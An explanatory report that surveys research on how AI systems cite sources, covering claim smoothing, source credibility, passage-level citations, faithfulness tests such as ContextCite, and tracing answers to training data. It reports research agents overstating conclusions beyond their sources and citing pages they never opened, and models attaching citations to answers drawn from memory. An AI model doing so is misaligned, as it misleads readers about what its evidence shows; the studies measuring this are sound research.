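The overviews' medical answers earned 38.2% of the available points on checklists written by physicians. Their accuracy was unrelated to the share of statements that their citations supported.

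### Claims that go further than their sources

A cited page can support part of a conclusion while other cited pages limit it. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) use "smoothing" to describe a report that leaves out such limits. In one of their examples, a report said that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data. The sources showed that the method reduced the problem, but performance still fell as the data became more uneven.

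To measure smoothing, the researchers extract the main conclusions from a report. One LLM agent searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports each conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge compares the conclusion with both sets of evidence and gives a score from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

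On one of the four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT 5.6 Sol scored at least 3, compared with 29% from GPT 5.6 Luna, 52% from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be somewhat too high. A human annotator scored a sample of the conclusions and gave at least 3 to only 62% of those that the judge had scored at least 3. The two annotators gave the same score 58% of the time.

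One likely cause is that the agents often cited pages they had not opened. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on what the search tool returned, which for Luna was usually a few hundred characters per page. Those excerpts may leave out conditions and exceptions that appear later in a document.

The researchers then gave both models the full text of the pages they had cited and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the pages or only the instructions helped much less. The improved reports mostly kept the same conclusions, but added limits and dropped words that made the findings sound final.

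### Is it a good source?

A page can support a claim exactly and still be a poor reason to believe it. *Verified Misguidance* examines both support and this second problem, using a dataset called CiteTrace. Seo, Jeong and colleagues took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, covering subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They put all 11,200 questions to ten models and could assess 761,495 of the citations in the answers. Each citation received a score from 1 to 5 on each of three dimensions, with a 1 or 2 counting as a failure.

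| Dimension | Question for the judge | Example of a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent–purpose alignment | Does the page's purpose suit the user's need? | A promotional page for a factual question | 5.1% |
| Source suitability | Is this type of source credible for the subject? | A personal blog for a medical question | 27.1% |
| Answer–source fidelity | Does the sentence reflect what the page says? | A claim that the page doesn't contain | 30.6% |

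For the first two dimensions, an LLM judge classifies the question and the page, and a fixed table supplies the score. Specialists checked the tables, but a page that is unusually good for its type gets no extra credit. A careful article by a heart surgeon on a personal blog would get the same suitability score as any other medical blog post.

Models that did well on one dimension often did badly on another. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations, but 42.3% of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku failed on fidelity only 12.3% of the time, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but they cited different sources. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs, and most of the citations to those blogs failed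 on fidelity.

The paper counts a citation as structurally misleading if it fails on any of the three dimensions. The published overlaps imply that this includes about 53% of all citations, many of which accurately reflect their pages. The share of responses with at least one such citation ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for a Grok model, the worst of the ten models. The paper's introduction says that up to 90% of users encounter at least one such citation, and its abstract says up to 96%, but the researchers didn't study users, and "up to" refers to the worst model.

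The share of responses with at least one failed citation rises with the number of citations per response. Claude Sonnet failed on fidelity in 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses had at least one such failure. This share also doesn't measure harm, since one unsuitable source among a dozen may not change what the reader believes.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, examine the quality of sources in more detail and leave support aside. They collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems in response to 100 questions, and an LLM judge scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures:

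- three for content: relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity
- five for the page and its publisher: freshness, openness about ownership, accountability of the author, reputation of the site and clarity of layout

In the overall score, each content measure has 1.5 times the weight of the other measures. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4. Google's ordinary search results scored 79.9, and the lowest score was 78.3. Apart from GPT-5's lead, the differences are small. The researchers checked their judge against human grades for only 45 pages, and the judge's freshness scores differed from the human average by 0.91 points. One author works at GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

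GPT-5's lead on SourceBench came from its scores for authority and objectivity. It scored 3.92 on relevance, slightly below Google search at 3.95. SourceBench compares pages only with the question, so a page could get full marks on all eight measures without supporting the sentence that cites it.

The two audits of AI Overviews also reached different conclusions about source quality. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score for each website and found that the cited sites were more credible than the other results on the first page. Agnoli and colleagues looked for features of the page, such as a named author with credentials, dates and disclosure of funding, and found that the cited pages did worse than the top five results on four of six criteria. A reputable health site could do well on the first measure and badly on the second if its articles lacked these details.

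### Questions that attract misinformation

Poor sources are more dangerous on subjects where false claims are common. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They presented each claim in six ways, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from a user who already believed it. They used published credibility ratings to classify the cited websites and left out unrated sites.

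| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations citing disinformation | Claims supported by cited sources | Claims supported by credible sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Few sources were non-credible, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, so disinformation sites appeared in 15% of its conversations. GPT-4o had the highest share of non-credible sources on any single topic, at 4.6% of its rated sources on the war in Ukraine. Most of the disinformation sources on that topic had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The two OpenAI models gave slightly more non-credible sources to users who already believed the claim, but the difference was within the margin of error.

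Vykopal and colleagues report much higher support figures than Onweller and colleagues do for OpenAI's models. One reason may be that Vykopal's team checked text without its own citation against every source in the conversation. This method tests whether the sources as a whole support the answer, but it does not penalize a link in the wrong place.

When GPT-5 switched to a mode in which it reasons for longer, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% otherwise. It switched on its own in about 10% of conversations, so the questions may also have differed. The data come from late 2025, and newer assistants may cite different sources.

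### Citations to exact passages

When a citation only links to a long page, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) developed FullCite, a format in which every claim comes with the name of a document and a word-for-word passage from it. For the date of *Wonderwall Music*, the citation would name the discography and quote "released in November 1968".

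They tried three ways of getting a model to write such citations:

1. The prompt asks for the format, and the model may or may not follow it.
2. A program restricts the model's choice of next token while it writes a quotation, so that it can produce only text from the document.
3. The model writes freely, and a program then replaces an inexact quotation with the closest passage in the named document. The two must have a word overlap of at least 0.7, which is the number of different words they share divided by the number of different words in both together.

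The researchers tested two small open models on three sets of questions. They compared the cited documents and passages with reference lists and calculated an F1 score for each. Qwen3-8B got these results:

| Questions | Documents, prompt only | Passages, prompt only | Documents, with replacement | Passages, with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (general) | 33.9 | 12.8 | 81.0 | 61.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 58.1 | 6.2 | 49.3 | 24.2 |
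| ExpertQA (32 fields) | 56.4 | 5.6 | 53.9 | 28.4 |

In every case, finding the right document was easier than finding the right passage. Replacing inexact quotations improved the scores for passages but slightly lowered those for documents on two of the three datasets. The models also tended to cite the documents that came first. On BioASQ, where each question came with about five documents, 81.8% of citations were to the first two. Larger models might do better, but the study didn't test any.

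Quoting exact passages makes several of the checks easier. A program can detect an invented quotation by searching the document for the quoted words. A reader or an LLM judge can compare the claim with a sentence or two instead of a whole page. If the page changes later, readers can still see the text that the model attributed to it.

An accurate quotation can still fail to support a claim, for example if the next sentence in the source retracts it. Hirsch and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the full document supported the snippets that research agents had copied from it. Necessary context was missing from 3.8% of the snippets copied by AI-Q and 6.4% of those copied by MS-Agent. Readers who need to rely on a claim should therefore still check the text around the quotation.

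## Did the model use the document it cites?

A cited page can support a claim even if the model never used the page. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a retrieved page that happens to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this citation correct but not faithful. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document helped cause the statement. A faithful citation therefore satisfies both corroborative and contributive attribution.

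A reader who opens the cited page finds the same support for the answer whether the model used the page or answered from memory, but the difference matters when the page changes. If an airline cuts the time limit for refund claims from 90 days to 30, a model that reads the policy page will give the new limit, while one that answers from memory may cite the page and still give the old limit.

Some systems write the whole answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations can't be faithful. Systems that put documents in the input before answering might cite faithfully, but they could also fit a citation to an answer they already had. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.

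### Planting words in the wrong document

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that its developer had trained for RAG:

1. The model answers a question from five documents and adds citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

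The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. However, the test measures how often planting a phrase in a document leads the model to cite it, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared the results with runs where they planted nothing. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the input. Citations moved this way for about 14% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based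 questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set based on web pages.

When the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. The comparison showed that this figure is misleading as a sign of widespread post-rationalisation, because it was 100% without the planted words. The researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited.

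Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, each made by training the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, though differences smaller than about seven percentage points could have gone undetected.

These experiments show that matching words can determine where a citation goes, but not that the answer came from memory. In the Batman case, the model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then cited the wrong passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found a similar weakness inside Llama-3.1-8B using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names.

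### ContextCite, step by step

A removal test examines the answer instead of the citation. The evaluator deletes a passage, then either has the model write a new answer or measures how likely it now is to give the original one. The second method, called rescoring, can detect an effect too small to change the wording. Testing each sentence separately takes one run per sentence, which is slow for a document with hundreds of sentences.

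ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs fewer runs because it removes many sentences at once:

1. A program splits the context into sentences.
2. It makes random subsets, usually 32, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each subset, it calculates the probability *p* that the model would give the original statement.
4. It converts each probability to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
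5. It fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of most unhelpful sentences to zero.
6. It reads each remaining weight as that sentence's contribution.

Suppose a user asks when George Harrison's first solo album came out, and the model replies "In November 1968". The context has three sentences:

- A: George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*.
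- B: *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968.
- C: Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles.

With three sentences, a program can try all eight subsets. In this invented example, C makes no difference:

| Sentences present, with or without C | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 2 |
| B | 0.73 | 1 |
| A | 0.12 | −2 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −3 |

The linear model log-odds = −3 + 1 × A + 4 × B + 0 × C fits these figures exactly. Each letter is 1 if that sentence is present and 0 if not. B contributes most, A contributes a little, and C contributes nothing. LASSO would make the weights slightly smaller.

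Now suppose A and B both give the date of Harrison's first solo album, so either is enough:

| Sentences present, with or without C | Probability of the answer | Log-odds | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 2 | 3.25 |
| A or B alone | 0.88 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −3 | −1.75 |

Either of the two sentences is enough to support the answer, so removing one at a time would suggest that neither matters. ContextCite avoids this mistake because about a quarter of its random subsets lack both sentences. However, it gives each sentence a weight of 2.5, so it wrongly predicts that removing just one would make the answer less likely.

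ContextCite would also fail with more repetition. If ten sentences gave the date, a random subset would omit all ten only about once in 1,024 tries. With 32 subsets, the chance that at least one omits all ten is about 3%, so all ten sentences would probably get weights near zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few subsets and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones, but that check would reveal the problem only if one of the held-back subsets omitted all ten sentences.

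Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In the paper's example, "He" in "He sometimes visits San Francisco" refers to Charlie, but if the sentence about Charlie is deleted, it refers to John. Earlier sentences in an answer can also hide a source's contribution to later ones. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can work it out from the previous sentence.

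### Cheaper estimates from attention

ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the original answer. A method that needs less compute uses attention weights, numbers that control how much information the model takes from each earlier token as it writes. Averaging these weights across the model's many attention heads worked fairly well for Llama-3-8B in the ContextCite experiments but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

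*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns which attention heads to rely on. The researchers ran 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples and fitted one coefficient per head to predict the effects. For a new answer, AT2 multiplies each head's attention to a sentence by that head's coefficient and adds up the results. It matched methods that use many removals per answer, but took less than half the time the model needs for one run.

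Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 answers, so AT2 saves computation only for a heavily used model. It also needs access to the model's internal values, which companies seldom give outsiders. Because AT2 learns to predict the effects of removal, its scores are ambiguous in the same ways as the results of a removal test.

### Removing the evidence from a fact-check

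In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly remove the evidence a model cites. In their Fact-Ablated Evaluation, a model reads a claim and a set of sentences, decides whether the sentences support or refute the claim, and cites its evidence. A program deletes the cited sentences and asks the model again, for four more rounds. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer "not enough information".

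The main measure, immediate sensitivity, is 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, where *a*₀ is the accuracy before any removal and *a*₁ the accuracy after the first. A higher score means that more of the correct verdicts disappeared with the evidence. On FEVER's Wikipedia-based claims, the published scores imply these accuracies:

| Model | Before removal | After one round | After four rounds | Immediate sensitivity |
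|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained with REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that the untrained models rely more on memory than on the evidence, but the table only partly supports this. Gemini's accuracy fell almost to zero by the fourth round, so its verdicts depended on some evidence. Many of the verdicts that survived the first round may have rested on other sentences that supported the same claim. The researchers acknowledge that leftover evidence makes it hard to isolate the effect of memory. Their conclusion is better supported for Llama and GPT-4o-mini, which still gave many correct verdicts after four rounds. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims,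 GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell below 1%, so its behaviour on FEVER may not be typical.

REAL, the researchers' training method, shows a model each claim with and without its evidence and teaches it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence is missing. Ordinary training on claims with their evidence gave similar accuracy (96.2%) but an immediate sensitivity of only 10.8%, perhaps because the model never had to withhold a verdict.

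Even a score near 100% doesn't prove that a model takes its verdict from the evidence. A model could check whether relevant evidence is present and then give a verdict from memory. That model would withhold its verdict if the evidence were deleted, and so would a model that had read the evidence carefully.

### What a removal test shows about cause

If the evaluator changes only the cited passage and the answer changes, the passage made a difference to that answer from that model. The test doesn't show how, and an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the passage.

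| Result | Possible reason | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same | Another passage gives the same fact | Remove both |
| Answer stays the same | The model learned the fact in training | Remove all the passages |
| Answer changes | The model took the fact from the passage | Replace the fact with a false one and see whether the answer follows |
| Answer changes | The passage prompted an answer from memory | Replace the fact with a false one and see whether the original answer returns |
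| Answer changes | The deletion altered the meaning of a nearby sentence | Replace the passage with a neutral one of similar form |

It is hardest to tell whether the model used a passage when the same fact is also in the model's memory. Either source might be enough to produce the answer, so removing the passage may not change the answer. If the model still answers correctly with no passages, that shows it could have used its memory, but not that it did so when the passage was there.

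### When the document contradicts the model's memory

Changing a fact in a retrieved passage makes the passage disagree with the model's memory, so the answer can show which one the model followed. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed dates and other values throughout the retrieved passages and asked each question again. If the model repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

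| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

For the four largest of the six models tested, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. The cited passages couldn't support the claims from memory, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage.

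The results depend on how the researchers edit the passages. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B was 8.5% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may follow a plausible wrong date but reject an absurd one, so the test partly measures how believable the false fact is. In an earlier version, the researchers forgot to edit the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

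Qwen2.5-14B also detected many of the changes. In about a quarter of all cases, it gave both the date in the passage and the date from its memory, and added a note that the source seemed wrong. This may be the most helpful response for a user, although it draws on both the passage and memory.

Entailment classifiers couldn't tell the two kinds of claim apart. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits ordinary use, where the passage and the memory usually agree. But in the experiment, the cited passages gave a different value, so a good classifier should have marked the claims as unsupported, and the failure to do so looks like a weakness of the classifiers.

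Abbas and colleagues also compared ten ways of detecting claims a model made from memory, without editing the passages. They scored each method by AUROC, where guessing gets 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. The best method, which compared the probability of the disputed word with and without the passages, averaged 0.79. They say that even this method measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

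### Using all of the relevant information and nothing else

A model can use a document and still omit necessary information or add details from memory. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines grounding more strictly than most researchers do: an answer must use all the necessary knowledge in the context and stay within it. In the paper's example, a company asks a model about a job applicant's résumé. The answer is unfair to the applicant if it omits a qualification, and to the other applicants if it adds one from the model's memory.

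They measure the two requirements separately. Precision is the share of facts in the answer that appear in the context, and recall is the share of necessary facts that appear in the answer. The grounding score is the F1 of precision and recall.

Checking only whether the right answer appears can hide large differences in grounding. Llama2-13b gave the right answer 81.6% of the time and its chat version 84.8%, but their grounding scores were 26.1 and 55.9. Llama2-13b tended to write long answers that mixed in facts from memory.

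Across the 25 models in the study, all from 2023 or earlier, recall was generally lower than precision. Adding related but unnecessary documents lowered the grounding score by an average of 10.7 points, more than twice the average drop when annotators changed key facts in the context. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) also found that models don't use all the information they receive and use less from later parts of the context. Prompting models to reason step by step made this worse.

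Lee and colleagues' precision score doesn't show where a fact came from. A fact the model remembers counts as grounded if it also appears in the context, even if the model never used the context. The versions with changed facts partly solve this, because a model that repeats the original fact gets a lower precision score.

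## Can an answer be matched to documents in the training data?

Matching an answer to training documents requires access to those documents, and most developers don't publish theirs. Publishing a model's weights doesn't help. For their study of memorised text, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed models with fully public training data, which ruled out most models with public weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* that such a summary isn't searchable. Developers can still search their own data privately.

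Setting up a search also takes a lot of computation and storage. Barmina and colleagues used 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to index the roughly 6 trillion tokens of training data for the open model OLMo 3, and the index takes up 52 terabytes.

### Looking up exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its full training data. It works for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The training data for OLMo 2 32B contains 3.2 billion documents, totaling 4.6 trillion tokens.

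An answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 spans (458 × 459 / 2), so comparing each one with the whole collection would take far too long. OLMoTrace uses a suffix array instead. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, and a suffix array lists every suffix in alphabetical order, so a program can look up a phrase much like a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

Suppose the training data consists of two documents:

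- A: "the album came out in November 1968"
- B: "the film came out in May 1968"

Each has seven words, so there are 14 suffixes. In order, the first five are:

1. 1968 (A)
2. 1968 (B)
3. album came out in November 1968 (A)
4. came out in May 1968 (B)
5. came out in November 1968 (A)

A model answers "his album came out in May 1968". To find the longest match that starts at "album", the program looks up "album came out in May 1968", the rest of the answer from that word on. Neither document contains this phrase, but the search ends where the phrase would be in the list, between entries 2 and 3. The suffix whose beginning matches the most of the phrase must be one of these two neighbours. Entry 2 shares none of the phrase's opening words and entry 3 shares the first four, so the longest match is "album came out in". The program finds it with a single lookup instead of trying "album", then "album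 came", and so on.

| Lookup starts at | Longest match | Document | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| his | None | | |
| album | album came out in | A | Yes |
| came | came out in May 1968 | B | Yes |
| out | out in May 1968 | B | No, part of a longer match |
| in | in May 1968 | B | No, part of a longer match |
| May | May 1968 | B | No, part of a longer match |
| 1968 | 1968 | A and B | No, part of a longer match |

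The two remaining matches cover every word of the answer except "his", but the answer is wrong because it combines the album from one document with the date from the other.

### From matches to documents

OLMoTrace applies this search to real answers as follows:

1. It runs one lookup for each token of the answer, all in parallel. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word.
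2. It drops every match that lies inside a longer one.
3. It keeps the K least probable matches, where K = ⌈0.05 × L⌉ and L is the answer's length in tokens. For 458 tokens, 0.05 × 458 is 22.9, so it keeps 23.
4. It fetches up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
5. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight and ranks the documents by BM25, a score for shared words that gives rare words more weight. The user's question and the model's answer together serve as the search query.

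The third step calculates the probability of a match by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Five tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Two rare tokens that each make up one in 100,000 give the same figure, so a short name can rank as high as a longer stock phrase. When Liu and colleagues kept the longest matches instead, the documents they found were less relevant.

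Because the last step merges matches, OLMoTrace can highlight a phrase that no document contains. If it kept both matches from the toy example in a longer answer, it would highlight "album came out in May 1968" as one phrase. SimpleTrace, a version of the tool that Barmina and colleagues wrote for large batches, merges matches only if the combined phrase also occurs in the data.

Each lookup takes about 40 steps, because each step halves the part of the list left to search. The index is too large for memory, so each step requires two reads from disk, and the index is split into 12 parts. One token of the answer therefore requires 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads, and at 80,000 reads per second a 100-token answer takes 1.2 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds.

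GPT-4o graded the documents for relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). The first document shown averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the first documents and 55% of the top five got at least a 2, where 2 means the right topic but perhaps a different context. These grades may be slightly too high, since the developers used the same judge to tune the tool. They also measure only topic, so a document that contradicts the answer could get a 3.

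Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) includes an example in which the documents don't support the answer. Asked about vicarious trauma, the distress that people can develop from helping victims of trauma, OLMo 2 wrote that it can lead to "similar symptoms such as anxiety, depression, burnout" and other changes. OLMoTrace found parts of this sentence in documents about perfectionism, doctors' mental health, and nicotine and caffeine. These documents gave other causes for the symptoms.

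### Matches that mean little

People also write sentences that appear in training data. Barmina and colleagues searched OLMo 3's data for 2,000 everyday English sentences that volunteers had written for Tatoeba, a public collection, and found 826 of them word for word. Some may be there because the web pages used for training included Tatoeba itself, but many short sentences are common.

The same researchers had three models continue ordinary sentences and traced the outputs. The longest match in each output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, depending on the model and the data. Most outputs that matched a document in full were short, such as "Thank you!", and at most 0.03% of all outputs were full matches of 50 tokens or more. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, the average longest match rose to between 25 and 32 tokens. The models had no chat training, so results for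 a chatbot might differ.

Long matches can also be uninformative. Given no prompt, or only one common word, the models usually reproduced about as much training text as they did when given the start of a training document. Most of this text was software licences, code and templates that occur in many documents, so a match didn't point to any one source. SimpleTrace is also limited to ten documents per match, chosen at random, so it can miss the original. In a check with 360 texts copied from training documents, it found every text but missed the original document for three of them, each of which occurred in more than ten documents.

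### Paraphrases and renamed variables

Exact search fails when a model rewords its source. For example, "November 1968 saw the release of the album" states the same fact as document A, but the only phrases they share are "November 1968" and "the album".

Computer code shows how quickly small changes break a match, because programmers and models often rename variables to fit a new project. Gurioli and colleagues cut fragments from real code files, replaced some of the frequent words in them with random strings, and tested whether a search could find the original among 100,000 files. They scored each search by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right file comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, then averages the results. Here the scores are percentages:

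| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A seven-token fragment rarely contains a renamed word, so OLMoTrace can often match all of it. In a longer fragment, each renamed word splits the match into shorter pieces, which occur in many files.

HybridSourceTracker first finds 100 files that are similar overall to the code being traced, then compares their fingerprints with the code's. It makes fingerprints by converting every run of five characters into a number and keeping the smallest number from each group of four neighbouring runs. Files that share many fingerprints are probably related. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints from runs that overlap its name.

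The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace. The paper describes OLMoTrace's test as using renamed code, while HybridSourceTracker's scores come from a test that applied the renaming procedure half the time. This difference probably doesn't explain the 45-point gap, because heavier renaming lowered HybridSourceTracker's average score by only about four points. The fragments also came from files written by human programmers, and code that a model has restructured or pieced together from several files would be harder to trace.

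For prose, Ruckdeschel and colleagues keep the exact-match index but also search for related terms. Their program prompts a language model for alternatives, such as "compassion fatigue" for "vicarious trauma", looks for documents that contain certain pairs of terms near each other, and ranks the results by relevance. They split part of OLMo 2's answer about vicarious trauma into 11 claims and searched the same 4.6 trillion tokens for each claim. When they ranked OLMoTrace's documents together with the new ones, none of OLMoTrace's ranked above 46th.

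The top documents were on the right subject, but they didn't all support the claim. For the claim that burnout is a symptom of vicarious trauma, the first result was about how resilience can "mitigate the effects of burnout". The test covered only one answer, so it shows what the method can find but not how often it succeeds.

### Searching by meaning

Comparing meanings is a more general way to find reworded sources. An embedding model can give passages with similar meanings similar vectors (lists of numbers), so a program can search for the stored vectors closest to the answer's vector.

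Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built such a search for Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights:

1. A program cuts the training text into about 11 billion passages, and an embedding model turns each into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
2. The program compresses each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64. Uncompressed, the vectors would fill about 45 terabytes, while the finished index takes up 808 gigabytes.
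3. When someone wants to trace an answer, the program splits it into passages, runs each through Steerling and averages the model's internal values over the passage.
4. A small neural network converts this average into a vector of the kind stored in the index. This step is necessary because a different model produced the stored vectors.
5. The program returns the training passages with the closest vectors.

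Madsen and colleagues tested the index by searching for 1,000 of its own passages. The passage was among the first ten results 96.8% of the time, so the compression loses little. But the test skips the fourth step, and it can't show whether the passages found for a new answer have anything to do with how the model produced it. The researchers call the method a proxy for influence and say it doesn't give a causal account.

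### Invented articles with known sources

For most answers, nobody knows the true source, so it is hard to tell whether a search found it. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) avoids this problem by using made-up facts. Language models wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that don't exist, and the researchers trained nine existing models further on these articles. They then asked the models questions about the articles and tested whether each search method could find the article behind each answer.

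The researchers also made several altered versions of each article. Paraphrases keep the facts and count as correct results. "Anti-documents" keep the subject, the style and much of the wording, but omit or change the facts that answer the questions. For an article about an invented lighthouse, an anti-document might leave out the year it was built. A search based only on similarity would still rank that anti-document highly, even though it doesn't support an answer about the year.

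The results show how often a correct document was among the first ten:

| Type of question | Best of 11 text searches | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average of all five types | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

The first column shows the best text search for each model and type of question, which makes it a demanding comparison. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a measure of whether a document pushes the model's internal values towards the answer. ScoringModel learns from answers with known sources, with anti-documents as examples of wrong matches. Anyone auditing an ordinary model would first have to create such answers, for instance by adding invented articles to the training data, as Li and colleagues did.

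Even ScoringModel failed on most indirect questions, which refer to the subject in a roundabout way. The anti-documents may also complicate the scoring, because the extra training text apparently included them. A model could have learned an altered fact from an anti-document, and the true source of its answer would then count as a wrong result.

Searching by shared words found almost nothing in this test, with a success rate of 0.1% or less on the two models reported in most detail. However, the method used, MinHash, estimates what share of their word sequences two texts have in common, so a short answer scores low against any full article, including its source. BM25, another word-matching method, doesn't have this weakness, and according to *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026), it often does well at tracing facts. Li and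 colleagues didn't test BM25, so their results don't show that matching words is useless.

### Teaching a model to name its documents

A developer can also prepare for tracing during training, as Khalifa and colleagues did with their documents about invented people. They gave each document an identifier made from the surnames of the people in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They used questions about half of the documents to teach a model with 1.1 billion weights to cite them, and tested it on the other half. A program restricted the model's citations to identifiers that existed.

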